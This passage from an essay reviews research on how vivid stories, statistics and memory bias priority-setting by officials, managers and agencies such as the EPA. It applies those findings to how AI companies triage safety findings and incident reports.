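Musolff and colleagues explain the remaining effect by mental simulation. A story about a brilliant leadership team brings other well-run companies to mind, and these raise the reader's general sense of how good this company is likely to be. The reader takes the analyst's verdict into account only after that. On learning that the verdict was about another company, the reader can discount it but can't undo the earlier change in impression, either because they have forgotten their starting point or because they never noticed the change.

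An experiment with another 1,000 people looked for this process. After a discredited story, they rated the vividness of their mental picture of the company at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 3.0 after a discredited bare verdict. They also recorded themselves describing the company, and software rated how positive their voices sounded. The gap in tone between people who had heard good news and people who had heard bad news was about twice as large after stories as after bare verdicts. These results fit the explanation well, but they don't show that the mental pictures caused the wrong guesses.

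People were also slightly more confident after discredited stories, at 41.6 on a 100-point scale against 37.6. Confidence rose as guesses moved further from 50, and it rose more steeply after stories.

In two of the experiments, Musolff and colleagues asked participants whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among those who said they hadn't, the story's remaining effect was 0.89 points, compared with 2.95 for everyone, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.096). Most of the effect therefore came from people who knew the story had influenced them. Musolff and colleagues think these people noticed the story's influence but couldn't fully correct for it. But some may have been following a hunch because they had nothing else to go on and little to lose, since a guess that was four points off reduced their expected earnings by less than a cent. Low stakes can't explain the whole result,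 however, because bare verdicts carried the same stakes and hardly changed anyone's guess.

### When an incident report is corrected

Suppose the chat logs in finding A turn out to come from another company's product. Some weaker evidence remains, and the probability that the finding is real should fall from 0.95 to 0.3, which lowers A's score from 9.5 to 3. If the story still raised the reviewer's estimate by three percentage points, to 0.33, A would score 3.3, well below B's 12.

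The proportional error is larger when a correction should bring the probability close to zero. If the probability should fall to 0.01 and the reviewer stops at 0.04, A's score is four times too high, but it is still only 0.4. An error this small would matter mainly between findings with very similar scores, or if a team kept spending a little time on many reports it should have closed.

It is hard to know whether the three-point figure applies to incident reports. Musolff and colleagues point out that their stories were short, generic and about fictional companies. A death is far more upsetting than a paragraph about management, and a reviewer may have lived with the story for weeks before the correction arrives. Both could increase the effect that remains after the correction.

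Other differences could make the effect smaller. Participants had no other information about the companies, so even a faint impression could move their guesses, whereas a reviewer has logs, test results and colleagues who may disagree. A wrong guess cost participants a fraction of a cent, and a reviewer has more at stake. Reviewers also do this for a living, and experiments on officials and professionals can help show whether that makes stories sway them less.

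Real corrections are also less tidy than the one in the experiment, which was certain and cancelled everything. A company might learn, for example, that its chatbot did talk to the victim but that the most alarming message came from a different app. The reviewer then has to keep part of the story and discard the rest, with no equivalent of the experiment's 50 to return to. Musolff and colleagues suggest that a correction might work better if it were also a story, but they didn't test this.

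## What happens once the statistic is forgotten?

In most of the experiments above, people answered within minutes of reading the evidence. Triage can take much longer. A reviewer may read a test result the day it arrives and help rank it three weeks later, after forgetting the number. The reviewer then has to rely on whatever comes to mind.

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman introduced the availability heuristic to describe judgements of this kind. They thought it usually worked, because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

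In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 very famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. The true difference was only one name, so most people were probably guessing, but random guesses would have split about evenly.

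### Ease or quantity?

Listeners may have gone by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have remembered more of them. To find out which matters, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked 40 students to describe either six or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Six were fairly easy to think of, but 12 were hard. Students who described 12 rated themselves as less assertive (5.2 out of 10) than those who described six (6.3), whereas they should have felt more assertive if people go by the number of examples. Describing unassertive behaviour had the opposite effect, with assertiveness ratings of 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after 12.

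People seemed to reason that if examples were this hard to find, they couldn't be typical. The pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in this experiment (p = 0.07) but was significant in a second one with 158 students.

The famous finding may not be real. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which publication bias might have inflated. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of it. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data and showed that the estimate depended heavily on seven results from samples of fewer than ten people. When larger studies counted for more, the corrected effect was almost exactly zero. Two large attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment also failed, one with 1,323 people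 and another, by Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, with 661.

These failures do little to weaken the case that memorable incidents distort triage. A reviewer who remembers three chatbot deaths and none of the test results will overrate the deaths, whether or not they came to mind easily. Schwarz and colleagues quote the psychologist Shelley Taylor's complaint that this version of the heuristic is rather trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind". Although it may be trivial as psychology, it could still lead reviewers to act on findings in the wrong order.

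### Misjudged causes of death

In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to judge how common various causes of death were. *Availability*, from Read the Sequences, reports that people thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, which in fact caused about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common.

An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders than about suicides, which wouldn't mean their memories are at fault. Someone with a perfect memory who estimated death rates from the news would make the same mistake, because the news is a skewed sample. Tversky and Kahneman's listeners heard a recording that included every name, so a skewed sample can't explain their mistake. In triage, skewed samples and faulty memory need different solutions. A reviewer with a poor memory needs to see the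 full list of findings, but a full list won't help if it comes from a database that over-represents dramatic incidents.

### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann measured how quickly stories and statistics lose their influence. They told 985 people about three imaginary products, each with a set of reviews. As with the imaginary companies earlier, the best starting guess was 50%, this time for the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive.

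For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as that four out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they learned whether one randomly chosen review was positive and read a six- or seven-sentence story about the reviewer's experience. One story described a customer called Justin who got stale fish, sushi that fell apart and a rude waiter. For the third product, they learned nothing more. They then guessed the chance that a random review was positive, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30. A day later, they guessed again without seeing the information. They had known in advance that these guesses would count too.

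Nobody can say exactly how much Justin's bad evening should change a person's guess. The study therefore uses each participant's first guess to measure how much weight they gave the information. Participants learned nothing new before the second guess, so any change must come from memory.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, same day | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift from 50%, next day | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
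| Remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The statistic lost 73% of its effect in a day, while the story lost 33% (32% in the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, 2024). The next day, only 7% of participants could give the exact statistic, but 45% mentioned details from the story without being prompted. Just 1.5% mentioned their own earlier guess, so reviewers may not be able to rely on remembering how they first rated a finding.

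Most of the gap came from people who had forgotten the information entirely. Among those who remembered what kind of information they had seen and whether it was good or bad, the statistic's effect lasted about as well as the story's. The average shift of 5.6 points therefore combines many people whose estimates had returned to roughly 50% with a minority whose estimates had barely changed.

Emotion explains only a little of this. When the story contained neutral details instead of praise or complaints, 49% of people still remembered it correctly, far more than remembered the statistic.

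### Cues and interference

Graeber and colleagues' explanation is that a question works as a cue. Asked about the restaurant, people search for a memory that matches, and similar memories get in the way. In their model, unless someone remembers the exact facts, the chance of finding the right memory is

chance of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + combined similarity of all other memories to the right one)

Each similarity is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose four other memories compete with the right one. If each has a similarity of 0.5, the chance of recall is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If each has a similarity of 0.1, the chance is 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%. Statistics about reviews are all rather alike, so they should be harder to recall than Justin's sushi, which few other memories resemble.

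Several more experiments support this account. When people had only one product to remember, statistics faded about as slowly as stories, but the gap between the two grew as the number of products rose to three and then six. Stories could also interfere with each other. In one version, people read stories about a bar, a restaurant and a café. When all three described the decor, the bar story had an average effect of only 1.25 points a day later, significantly less than when the other two were about food and service.

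Another experiment made bare numbers more distinctive by having some participants who received a statistic, or a single rating with no story, imagine what a typical review would say. This made no meaningful difference to their first guesses. But a day later, the information still moved their guesses by 7.3 points, compared with 5.4 for people who hadn't imagined anything. The difference is small, but it is good evidence of distortion because the imagined details contained no evidence.

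The published version adds that people remember a story better when its content resembles the question prompting them to recall it. The 2022 working paper found weak or mixed support for that idea, so it is less certain than the finding about interference.

### A meeting long after the reading

In this invented example, a reviewer initially gives finding A, the chatbot harm with a named victim, and finding B, the abstract test result, each a 50% chance of needing urgent work. B's statistic raises the estimate for B by 20 points, to 70%, and A's story raises the estimate for A by 12 points, to 62%. If the effects fade at the published rates, B's 20 points shrink to 5.4 by the next day and A's 12 points shrink to 8.2. The reviewer now ranks A above B, at 58.2% to 55.4%.

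Nobody has exaggerated A. The reviewer takes both findings less seriously than before, and A moves ahead only because B's effect has faded faster. At these rates, a story that started with more than about 40% of the statistic's effect will be ahead after a day.

The experiment lasted one day, so it doesn't show how much would remain at a meeting three weeks later. The gap could be wider in a triage team, because the team may read dozens of similar test results. Statistics that carried bad news, as most safety statistics do, also faded faster than those with good news.

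But the same account predicts that some stories will fade too. If a team receives 30 similar complaints about a chatbot, the details should blur together, much as the three descriptions of decor did. The most unusual finding should be the easiest to remember, and that could be a strange test result with no victim. The agenda's wording may also matter, since "the teenager's death" is a much better memory cue than "evaluation 212".

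A reviewer who has the figures at the meeting can look up B's statistic and return to something like the original 70% and 62%. Graeber and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to writing the information down, so the 73% loss applies to unaided memory. A team that keeps good records and opens them before deciding should lose much less. But the story of Jamie's failed headache treatment swayed people who had the trial results in front of them, and records don't help when people make decisions in a corridor or a chat thread without opening the file.

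### When public attention feeds on itself

Forgetting matters less for an incident that everyone keeps talking about. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how such talk can build into an "availability cascade". Somebody expresses a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable. Some people join in because they assume the others know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Officials respond to the alarm, and people take the response as further evidence that the danger is real. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

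Their most detailed case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the local school board for $1. Houses and a school were later built there. After the old canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers ran stories of burnt children and black sludge. In early 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but said they weren't a threat.

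Lois Gibbs, a nearby resident, went door to door to organise protests and later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In August 1978 the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 a study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had checked it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Scientists later discredited the study, but Musolff and colleagues found that a story can keep some of its influence even after a correction. A state panel that endorsed none of the reports of serious illness had little effect on what followed.

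That May, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. By the end of the year Congress had created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Kuran and Sunstein say that nobody had proved that Love Canal was a significant danger to anyone. They compare it with smoking, which killed about 400,000 Americans a year and which the government tackled mainly through health warnings.

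Later health studies make the case less clear. New York State followed more than 6,000 former residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) could not show that their overall death rate from 1979 to 1996 differed from the rest of the state's. The same team's companion study, *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), reported higher-than-expected rates of some cancers, but Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* quotes the state's conclusion that residents had slightly fewer cancers overall than other New Yorkers.

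The evidence on children is more worrying. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an advocacy newsletter, described a study in which 12.1% of children born near the canal had serious birth defects, compared with 6.2% of a control group. Scott (2008) reports in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* that the state's preliminary findings also included a higher rate of birth defects. According to Reason, the final results show no unusual problem.

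Even a finding of no harm wouldn't prove that the evacuation was a mistake, because most of the follow-up covers years after the families had left and can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. The alarm also drew attention to other places. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, describes the alarm as a warning signal for communities with similar exposures, some of which may have been in more danger than Love Canal.

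Kuran and Sunstein accept that these campaigns often do good by forcing neglected problems into public debate. They chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the article can't show how often cascades lead to bad policy. In a footnote they "plead guilty" to exploiting their readers' availability heuristic by opening with Love Canal. The laws that followed chatbot deaths could be the result of another cascade, but a death can also lead to an outcry and a new law when the danger is real.

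A real danger can still be the wrong priority. Even if Love Canal harmed some children, the money spent on it might have saved more lives in a campaign against smoking. That argument assumes Congress would have spent the money on smoking, and Kuran and Sunstein offer no evidence that it would have. A triage team can reassign its hours more easily, unless nobody at the meeting is willing to say that a case involving a child's death should wait.

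## Are officials and professionals swayed too?

A reviewer may put the child's case first because they think it is more serious, or because they expect trouble if they put it second. Viscusi and Gayer, in *Behavioral Public Choice*, draw much the same distinction about governments. Officials can have the same biases as everyone else, and they also work under pressure from a public that has those biases. Either cause can produce the same ranking, but the remedies differ. Deleting the victim's name from the file might help a reviewer whom the story has misled, but it wouldn't help one who is worried about press coverage.

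Experiments can isolate an official's own reaction to a vivid story, because voters and reporters never see the individual answers. Real decisions involve much higher stakes, but records of them tend to mix the official's own reaction with pressure from voters and reporters.

### Legislators and a family's story

Guides for campaigners usually recommend telling politicians a story. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested that advice in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*. In late 2019 they emailed all 7,387 US state and territorial legislators with valid addresses, and the final sample had 623 people. Some read about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who had recently had a second baby and couldn't find good childcare they could afford. Others read a plain argument for the same three spending policies, the argument followed by a shortened story, or nothing. Participants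 then rated the policies on a seven-point scale and said how likely they were to act on them, for example by introducing one for debate.

Legislators who read the story supported the policies an average of 0.27 points less than those who read nothing, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .21). Intentions to act were also 0.36 points lower among the story's readers, which just reached significance (p = .044). These readers agreed more with objections to the policies, such as the claim that state spending on childcare is wasteful.

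The same texts had increased support among the general public in another experiment that autumn. The story did so regardless of party, and it was more effective than the plain argument among those least inclined to agree.

A p-value of .044 is weak evidence that stories backfire, because Winett and colleagues made many comparisons and had predicted the opposite result. The evidence that the story failed to win legislators over is stronger, since the reported figures imply that a benefit of more than about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale is unlikely.

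However, these legislators may have been hard to sway with any message. Republicans' support was almost three points lower than Democrats', and fiscal liberals averaged 6.36 out of 7 before they read anything. Most of the legislatures had debated childcare recently, so members may have had a record to defend. A triage team usually has no such history with a new safety finding, so a story might influence it more.

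Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may be sceptical of stories because they use them strategically themselves. An earlier experiment, *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support* (Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach, 2015), gives some idea of what that scepticism looks like. The researchers surveyed 496 state legislators about food deserts, poor areas with no supermarket nearby. Some read about Jason Footes, a real youth in Philadelphia who was struggling to lose weight. Others read an equivalent story about the city's children in general. Some in each group also saw a map of food deserts across the United States, and a separate group read nothing. Readers wrote down up to three thoughts, and everyone rated several policies, including grants to help independent grocers sell healthier food.

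| What legislators read | Counterarguments per person | Support for the grants (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's story | 0.46 | 3.10 |
| Jason's story and the map | 0.22 | 3.35 |
| Story about the city's children | 0.19 | 3.61 |
| Story about the city's children and the map | 0.22 | 3.34 |
| Nothing | not asked | 3.24 |

Jason's story on its own drew at least twice as many counterarguments as any other version. One legislator doubted that "the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem". Adding the map reduced counterarguments to the level of the other versions, perhaps because it showed that Jason's situation was common. In the Rokia experiment, statistics had the opposite effect and reduced gifts. Support for the grants followed a similar pattern, but support in each of the four groups was not detectably different from support among legislators who had read nothing.

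A triage officer should also ask whether a single case is typical. But both experiments used texts that openly argued for a policy, which an incident report seldom does, and neither asked participants to choose between two problems. Winett and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which stories did shift policymakers' attitudes. Fewer than one in ten invited legislators ended up in either sample, and Democrats were more likely to take part than Republicans.

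### Managers with money to allocate

Stories seem to have had more influence on people in business. In *Stories vs Statistics*, Wainberg (2018) gave managers and other people with significant business experience both statistics and anecdotes to use in a capital budgeting decision, which is a choice about a company's long-term investments. Experts doing familiar work are often less prone to biases that affect students, so Wainberg wanted to know whether training and professional duties would protect this group. The participants still ignored or underweighted the statistics in favour of the anecdotes, and made worse decisions as a result. A decision aid that encouraged them to think more scientifically reduced the problem.

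The managers' task resembles triage more closely than the legislators' task does, because managers had to decide where to put limited resources and had no party line to follow. They also had less reason to suspect they were being lobbied. These differences might explain why stories swayed managers and not legislators, but nobody has tested that explanation. If it is right, stories could also sway the reviewers who triage AI safety findings, since they are more like the managers.

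### When officials overlook the quality of the evidence

A story can also gain influence because officials don't notice how weak it is as evidence. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. They showed them tables comparing pairs of imaginary programmes in housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing, and asked which programme in each pair, if either, they would recommend. The tables covered 15 features, such as the size of the programme's effect, how researchers had evaluated it and what it cost. Spohn and colleagues varied these features at random to estimate how much each one mattered.

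| Change in the table | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of a non-significant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (not significant) |

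Officials gave a large effect about the same weight whichever method had produced it, even though a large effect in a study of 20 people could easily be a fluke and focus groups can't reliably measure effects. They also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated when the evaluation methods were no better, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect.

These results show that officials neglected the quality of the evidence, which could help or hurt a finding with a story. They don't show that officials prefer stories, because the programmes didn't come with any. Suppose a reviewer ignored the probability that each finding in the earlier example is real. A, the chatbot harm with a named victim, would rise only from 9.5 to 10, because it is almost certainly real. B, the abstract test result, would rise from 12 to 40. This bias would therefore favour B, whose evidence is weak but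 whose possible harm is large. It would help a story only if the story's own evidence was poor, as with an unverified account of a dramatic injury.

One result in the same experiment comes close to distortion as defined here. Programmes with large effects were over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. If unsafe answers rise from 1% to 2% of conversations, a report could accurately call this a 100% increase or an increase of one percentage point. The first description would favour the finding even without a vivid story.

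Only 0.7% of the 227,721 people whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. Those who responded may care more about research than their colleagues do, so the neglect could be worse among those who didn't. Only 2.5% of participants were elected officials, so the results mostly describe the staff who run programmes and advise on them. These staff resemble a triage team more than legislators do.

Officials sometimes take a study's size into account. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked US education officials to choose between pairs of studies about charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. They preferred studies that were larger, covered more sites or took place in districts like their own. But they, too, had no preference for experiments over studies that only measured correlations.

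Nakajima didn't tell officials what the studies had found, whereas Spohn and colleagues displayed the results prominently. People may pay attention to the quality of a study until they see an impressive result. If so, a triage team could judge how good the evidence is before learning how much harm it suggests, though neither experiment tested that.

In another part of the study, education officials predicted how charter schools would affect test scores and then received new information. They changed their predictions more when the information came from researchers than when it came from other officials. A brief, accessible explanation of how the researchers had reached their estimate made the change larger and longer-lasting. Six weeks later, the average official still gave the research nearly 20% of the weight and their original belief the rest. The effect of the bare statistics about restaurant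 reviews had mostly faded within a day. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but explaining a statistic may make it easier to remember.

### Good news and wide margins

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured more directly how far officials' reactions depart from what the evidence justifies. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants predicted the effect of cash transfers or school meals on school enrolment by assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes. After seeing two new results, they predicted again.

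The weight someone gave the new results is

weight = (new average prediction − old average prediction) ÷ (average new result − old average prediction)

If someone first expects a rise of 2 points, sees results averaging 4 and then predicts 3, they have given the results a weight of 0.5. A careful reasoner gives more weight to precise results than to imprecise ones, and the same weight to good and bad news of equal precision.

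These participants gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news in one analysis. In a stricter analysis that excluded people with weights below 0 or above 1, the gap was 0.08 and could have been due to chance. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error around each result, although this was significant in only one of three tests.

Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of these habits over six studies. The typical participant would end up expecting a rise of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1. That error is small, but the participant would also be too confident in the estimate, with a range of uncertainty 31% narrower than it should be.

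The study found no significant differences in bias between officials, aid staff, researchers and a comparison group of online workers. It might have missed small differences, but it gives no reason to assume that professional experience protects people from bias. It also doesn't show whether optimism about aid programmes would make a safety reviewer too quick to believe reassuring news about an AI system.

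Participants did respond to uncertainty when they were dividing money. In a separate task, 308 of them split funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers had wide margins of error, participants gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. A triage team can similarly spend a few hours checking a doubtful finding before committing ten weeks to a fix.

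### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

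*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) describes these storms, then presents much better evidence from 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance responded to 19% of them, and the main television networks covered roughly 10%.

Covered disasters received relief more often, but this is weak evidence that coverage led to relief, because severe disasters attract more coverage and more aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for events that changed the coverage without changing the need for relief. They used the Olympic Games, which fill airtime but have nothing to do with how bad a disaster is. They also measured how many minutes the networks spent on their top three stories in the 40 days after each disaster. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, those stories took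 up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast, leaving little time for other news.

When the top three news stories ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by 5 points and the chance of relief by 6. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

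That ratio is so large partly because deaths had a weak influence on relief. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by only about 10 percentage points, so a modest effect from the news could outweigh a very large difference in deaths, which is serious scope neglect whatever caused it.

The two effects of busy news periods also give a rough estimate of the effect of coverage. If a 4-point drop in the chance of coverage lowers the chance of relief by 3 points, then coverage raises the chance of relief by about 3 ÷ 4, or 75 points. The full calculation gives 68 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include 20. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which the networks cover when little else is happening. Some disasters, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, were certain to receive relief anyway. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg put the average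 effect at no more than about 16 points.

Officials might have neglected disasters during busy periods because they too were distracted. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the Olympic effect on relief was just as strong. They also dropped the third of disasters with the most competing news each year. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though the estimate became much less precise.

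This is the best evidence that attention unrelated to need changes which emergencies a government acts on. It is less clear that stories were responsible, because the study recorded only whether a disaster appeared on the news. A ten-second item with a death toll counted as much as an interview with a survivor.

The study also can't show how coverage influenced officials. They might have cared more about a disaster after seeing it on television, taken the coverage as a sign that Americans cared, wanted good publicity or responded to lobbying by citizens. The US ambassador in the affected country usually made the disaster declaration and would usually have known about a local disaster without American television, so outside pressure is a more likely explanation than the ambassador's own sympathy. Officials in Washington also had a say in larger grants, though. The official criteria required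 a response to be in the US government's interest, so an ambassador who counted public concern as part of that interest was arguably following the rules.

### Slow disasters and prepared ones

News coverage also favours particular kinds of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people for every death in a volcanic disaster to have the same chance of coverage. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, explained that in wars and famines "there are fewer spectacular events to report on". Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in newer and more international data. Across 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

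Officials often acted on slow disasters that television had ignored. The US disaster office responded to 30% of droughts, compared with 27% of volcanic disasters and 21% of earthquakes. Droughts in these records killed far more people on average, so they may still have received less help than they should have. Systemic AI risks look more like droughts than volcanoes, so officials may act on them even without television coverage.

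Politicians may do less about disasters that haven't happened yet, because voters give them little credit for preparing. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US government spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes their estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in later damage. A politician could know this figure, feel no special sympathy for the victims on television and still fund relief because voters reward it.

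Civil servants don't face elections, but they may anticipate what politicians want. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) studied decisions that staff at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency made after floods. The decisions varied with a county's alignment with the president, and the chance of one kind of decision fell by 4 points for each standard deviation of lost alignment. Pressure could influence a triage team in the same way, even if no one told it which finding to move up.

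### Which toxic sites to clean, and how thoroughly

According to *The Superfund Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, researchers used thousands of pages of official documents to work out the risks and costs at 150 sites in Superfund, the clean-up programme that followed Love Canal. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) estimated in *How costly is “clean”?* that the clean-up at most of these sites would prevent less than 0.1 cases of cancer per site, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented.

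Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, compared the EPA's target risk level at each of 130 sites with measures of efficiency, politics and bias. The targets depended largely on political factors and on biases in how people perceive risk, including the availability heuristic and anchoring (staying too close to an initial number). Political factors also affected how much the EPA spent per cancer case averted, especially at the least efficient sites.

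They also found that regulators did not distinguish between people who already lived near the waste and hypothetical future residents, which doesn't fit the usual account of vivid victims. Officials biased towards identifiable victims should have given the current residents more protection, since those residents had names and could appear on television. The hypothetical residents seem to have benefited from the EPA's cautious way of calculating risk, in which case a written procedure overrode whatever sympathy officials felt.

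Officials' own biases are hard to separate from public pressure here. If a chemical is notorious, officials may overestimate its danger, and local voters may also demand its removal. Viscusi and Hamilton included political variables to allow for this, but such variables can't capture all of the pressure, such as phone calls from angry residents. Some of what looks like biased judgement may therefore be a response to pressure.

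Officials also had to follow the law. Hamilton and Viscusi note that in 1986 Congress told the EPA to pursue permanent remedies with strict standards. The law also ranks sites by the risk to an individual, regardless of how many people face it. A book review from the Independent Institute, a think tank, gives an example of two sites that would each cost $200 million to clean up. At site A, 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of cancer. At site B, 40,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance. The law puts A first, although cleaning up A would prevent one expected case and cleaning up B four.

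Even an unbiased official who followed that rule would clean up the wrong site first, if the aim was to prevent as much cancer as possible. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* attributes the programme's problems partly to the law and partly to how regulators applied it. Officials are therefore partly responsible, but less than you might infer from the cost of $100 million per case.

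Other research makes the EPA look more careful. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper analysed decisions at over 100 Superfund sites and found that the agency did weigh costs. It preferred burning contaminated soil to containing it, but would pay only a limited amount extra to do so, up to $40 million at larger sites. They also found little evidence that the income or other social characteristics of nearby communities affected this trade-off. The EPA could therefore choose sensibly between cleanup methods and still spend too much on a site as a whole.

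None of these studies recorded whether a site had a well-known victim, so they can't show that a story about one family moved that family's site up the list. They do show that politics, legal rules and misjudged risks influenced clean-ups after a famous incident had created the programme.

### When the EPA ranked its own problems

For the EPA's 1987 report Unfinished Business, about 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems. They judged each problem separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and harm to things such as property. Then they compared the results with what the agency was working on.

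The EPA's effort didn't match its staff's risk ratings well. Indoor radon and other indoor air pollution ranked high for health risk but received relatively little effort. Hazardous waste sites received a lot, although staff rated their risks as medium or low. The report concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its staff's estimates of risk. *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996) observes that hazardous waste was still the American public's top environmental concern nine years later. By then, annual Superfund spending had grown from under $400 million in 1985 to over $1.4 billion.

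This comparison separates the two causes better than the Superfund data do. If EPA staff had shared the public's fears, their own ranking should have put waste sites near the top. It didn't, so public pressure better explains the mismatch. Much of that pressure reached the agency through Congress, which decided how much money each programme received and how the EPA had to use it.

The ranking still wasn't a list of what the EPA should have done first. Staff often had poor data and relied on judgement. They assessed the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending money on it. They also left out the cost of reducing each risk and whether the EPA had the legal power to do so. Radon, for example, seeps into private homes from the ground, so there is no polluter to regulate. A problem like that could cause high yearly harm and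 still score low in the benchmark formula.

Even with these limits, the 1987 comparison suggests that teaching EPA staff to resist vivid stories would have changed little. The staff had already ranked the risks differently from the public, but the agency still spent its money largely where the public and Congress wanted.

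## How do AI companies decide which findings come first?

The EPA published its staff's ranking of environmental risks, so outsiders could compare it with the agency's work. AI companies don't publish their internal triage records, so nobody outside can check whether a victim's story moved a finding up the list, or what else was on the list at the time. Outsiders can read the forms for reporting problems, the companies' written policies and a few accounts of decisions that went badly. Much of this material comes from OpenAI, so it gives a better picture of that company than of its competitors.

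Before a company fixes anything, somebody has to receive the finding, rate its severity, alert the people who can act and free up staff. A vivid story could influence each of these steps.

### How findings arrive

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, lists the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, complaints from users, regulators and the press.

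Press reports have the same skew as the incident databases built from them. A company that relied on either would have few slow harms on its list even before ranking them.

Reporting forms also affect which findings compete with each other. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms they studied from Anthropic and Google accept only security vulnerabilities. Google sends complaints about content elsewhere, and OpenAI has separate forms for vulnerabilities and safety incidents. A parent whose child was hurt and a researcher who has found a technical flaw would therefore probably write to different inboxes. If different teams read them, the parent's account could move ahead of other complaints in its queue, but not directly ahead of the technical flaw. Whoever decides how many people work on each queue would in effect choose between the two, and may never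 read either report.

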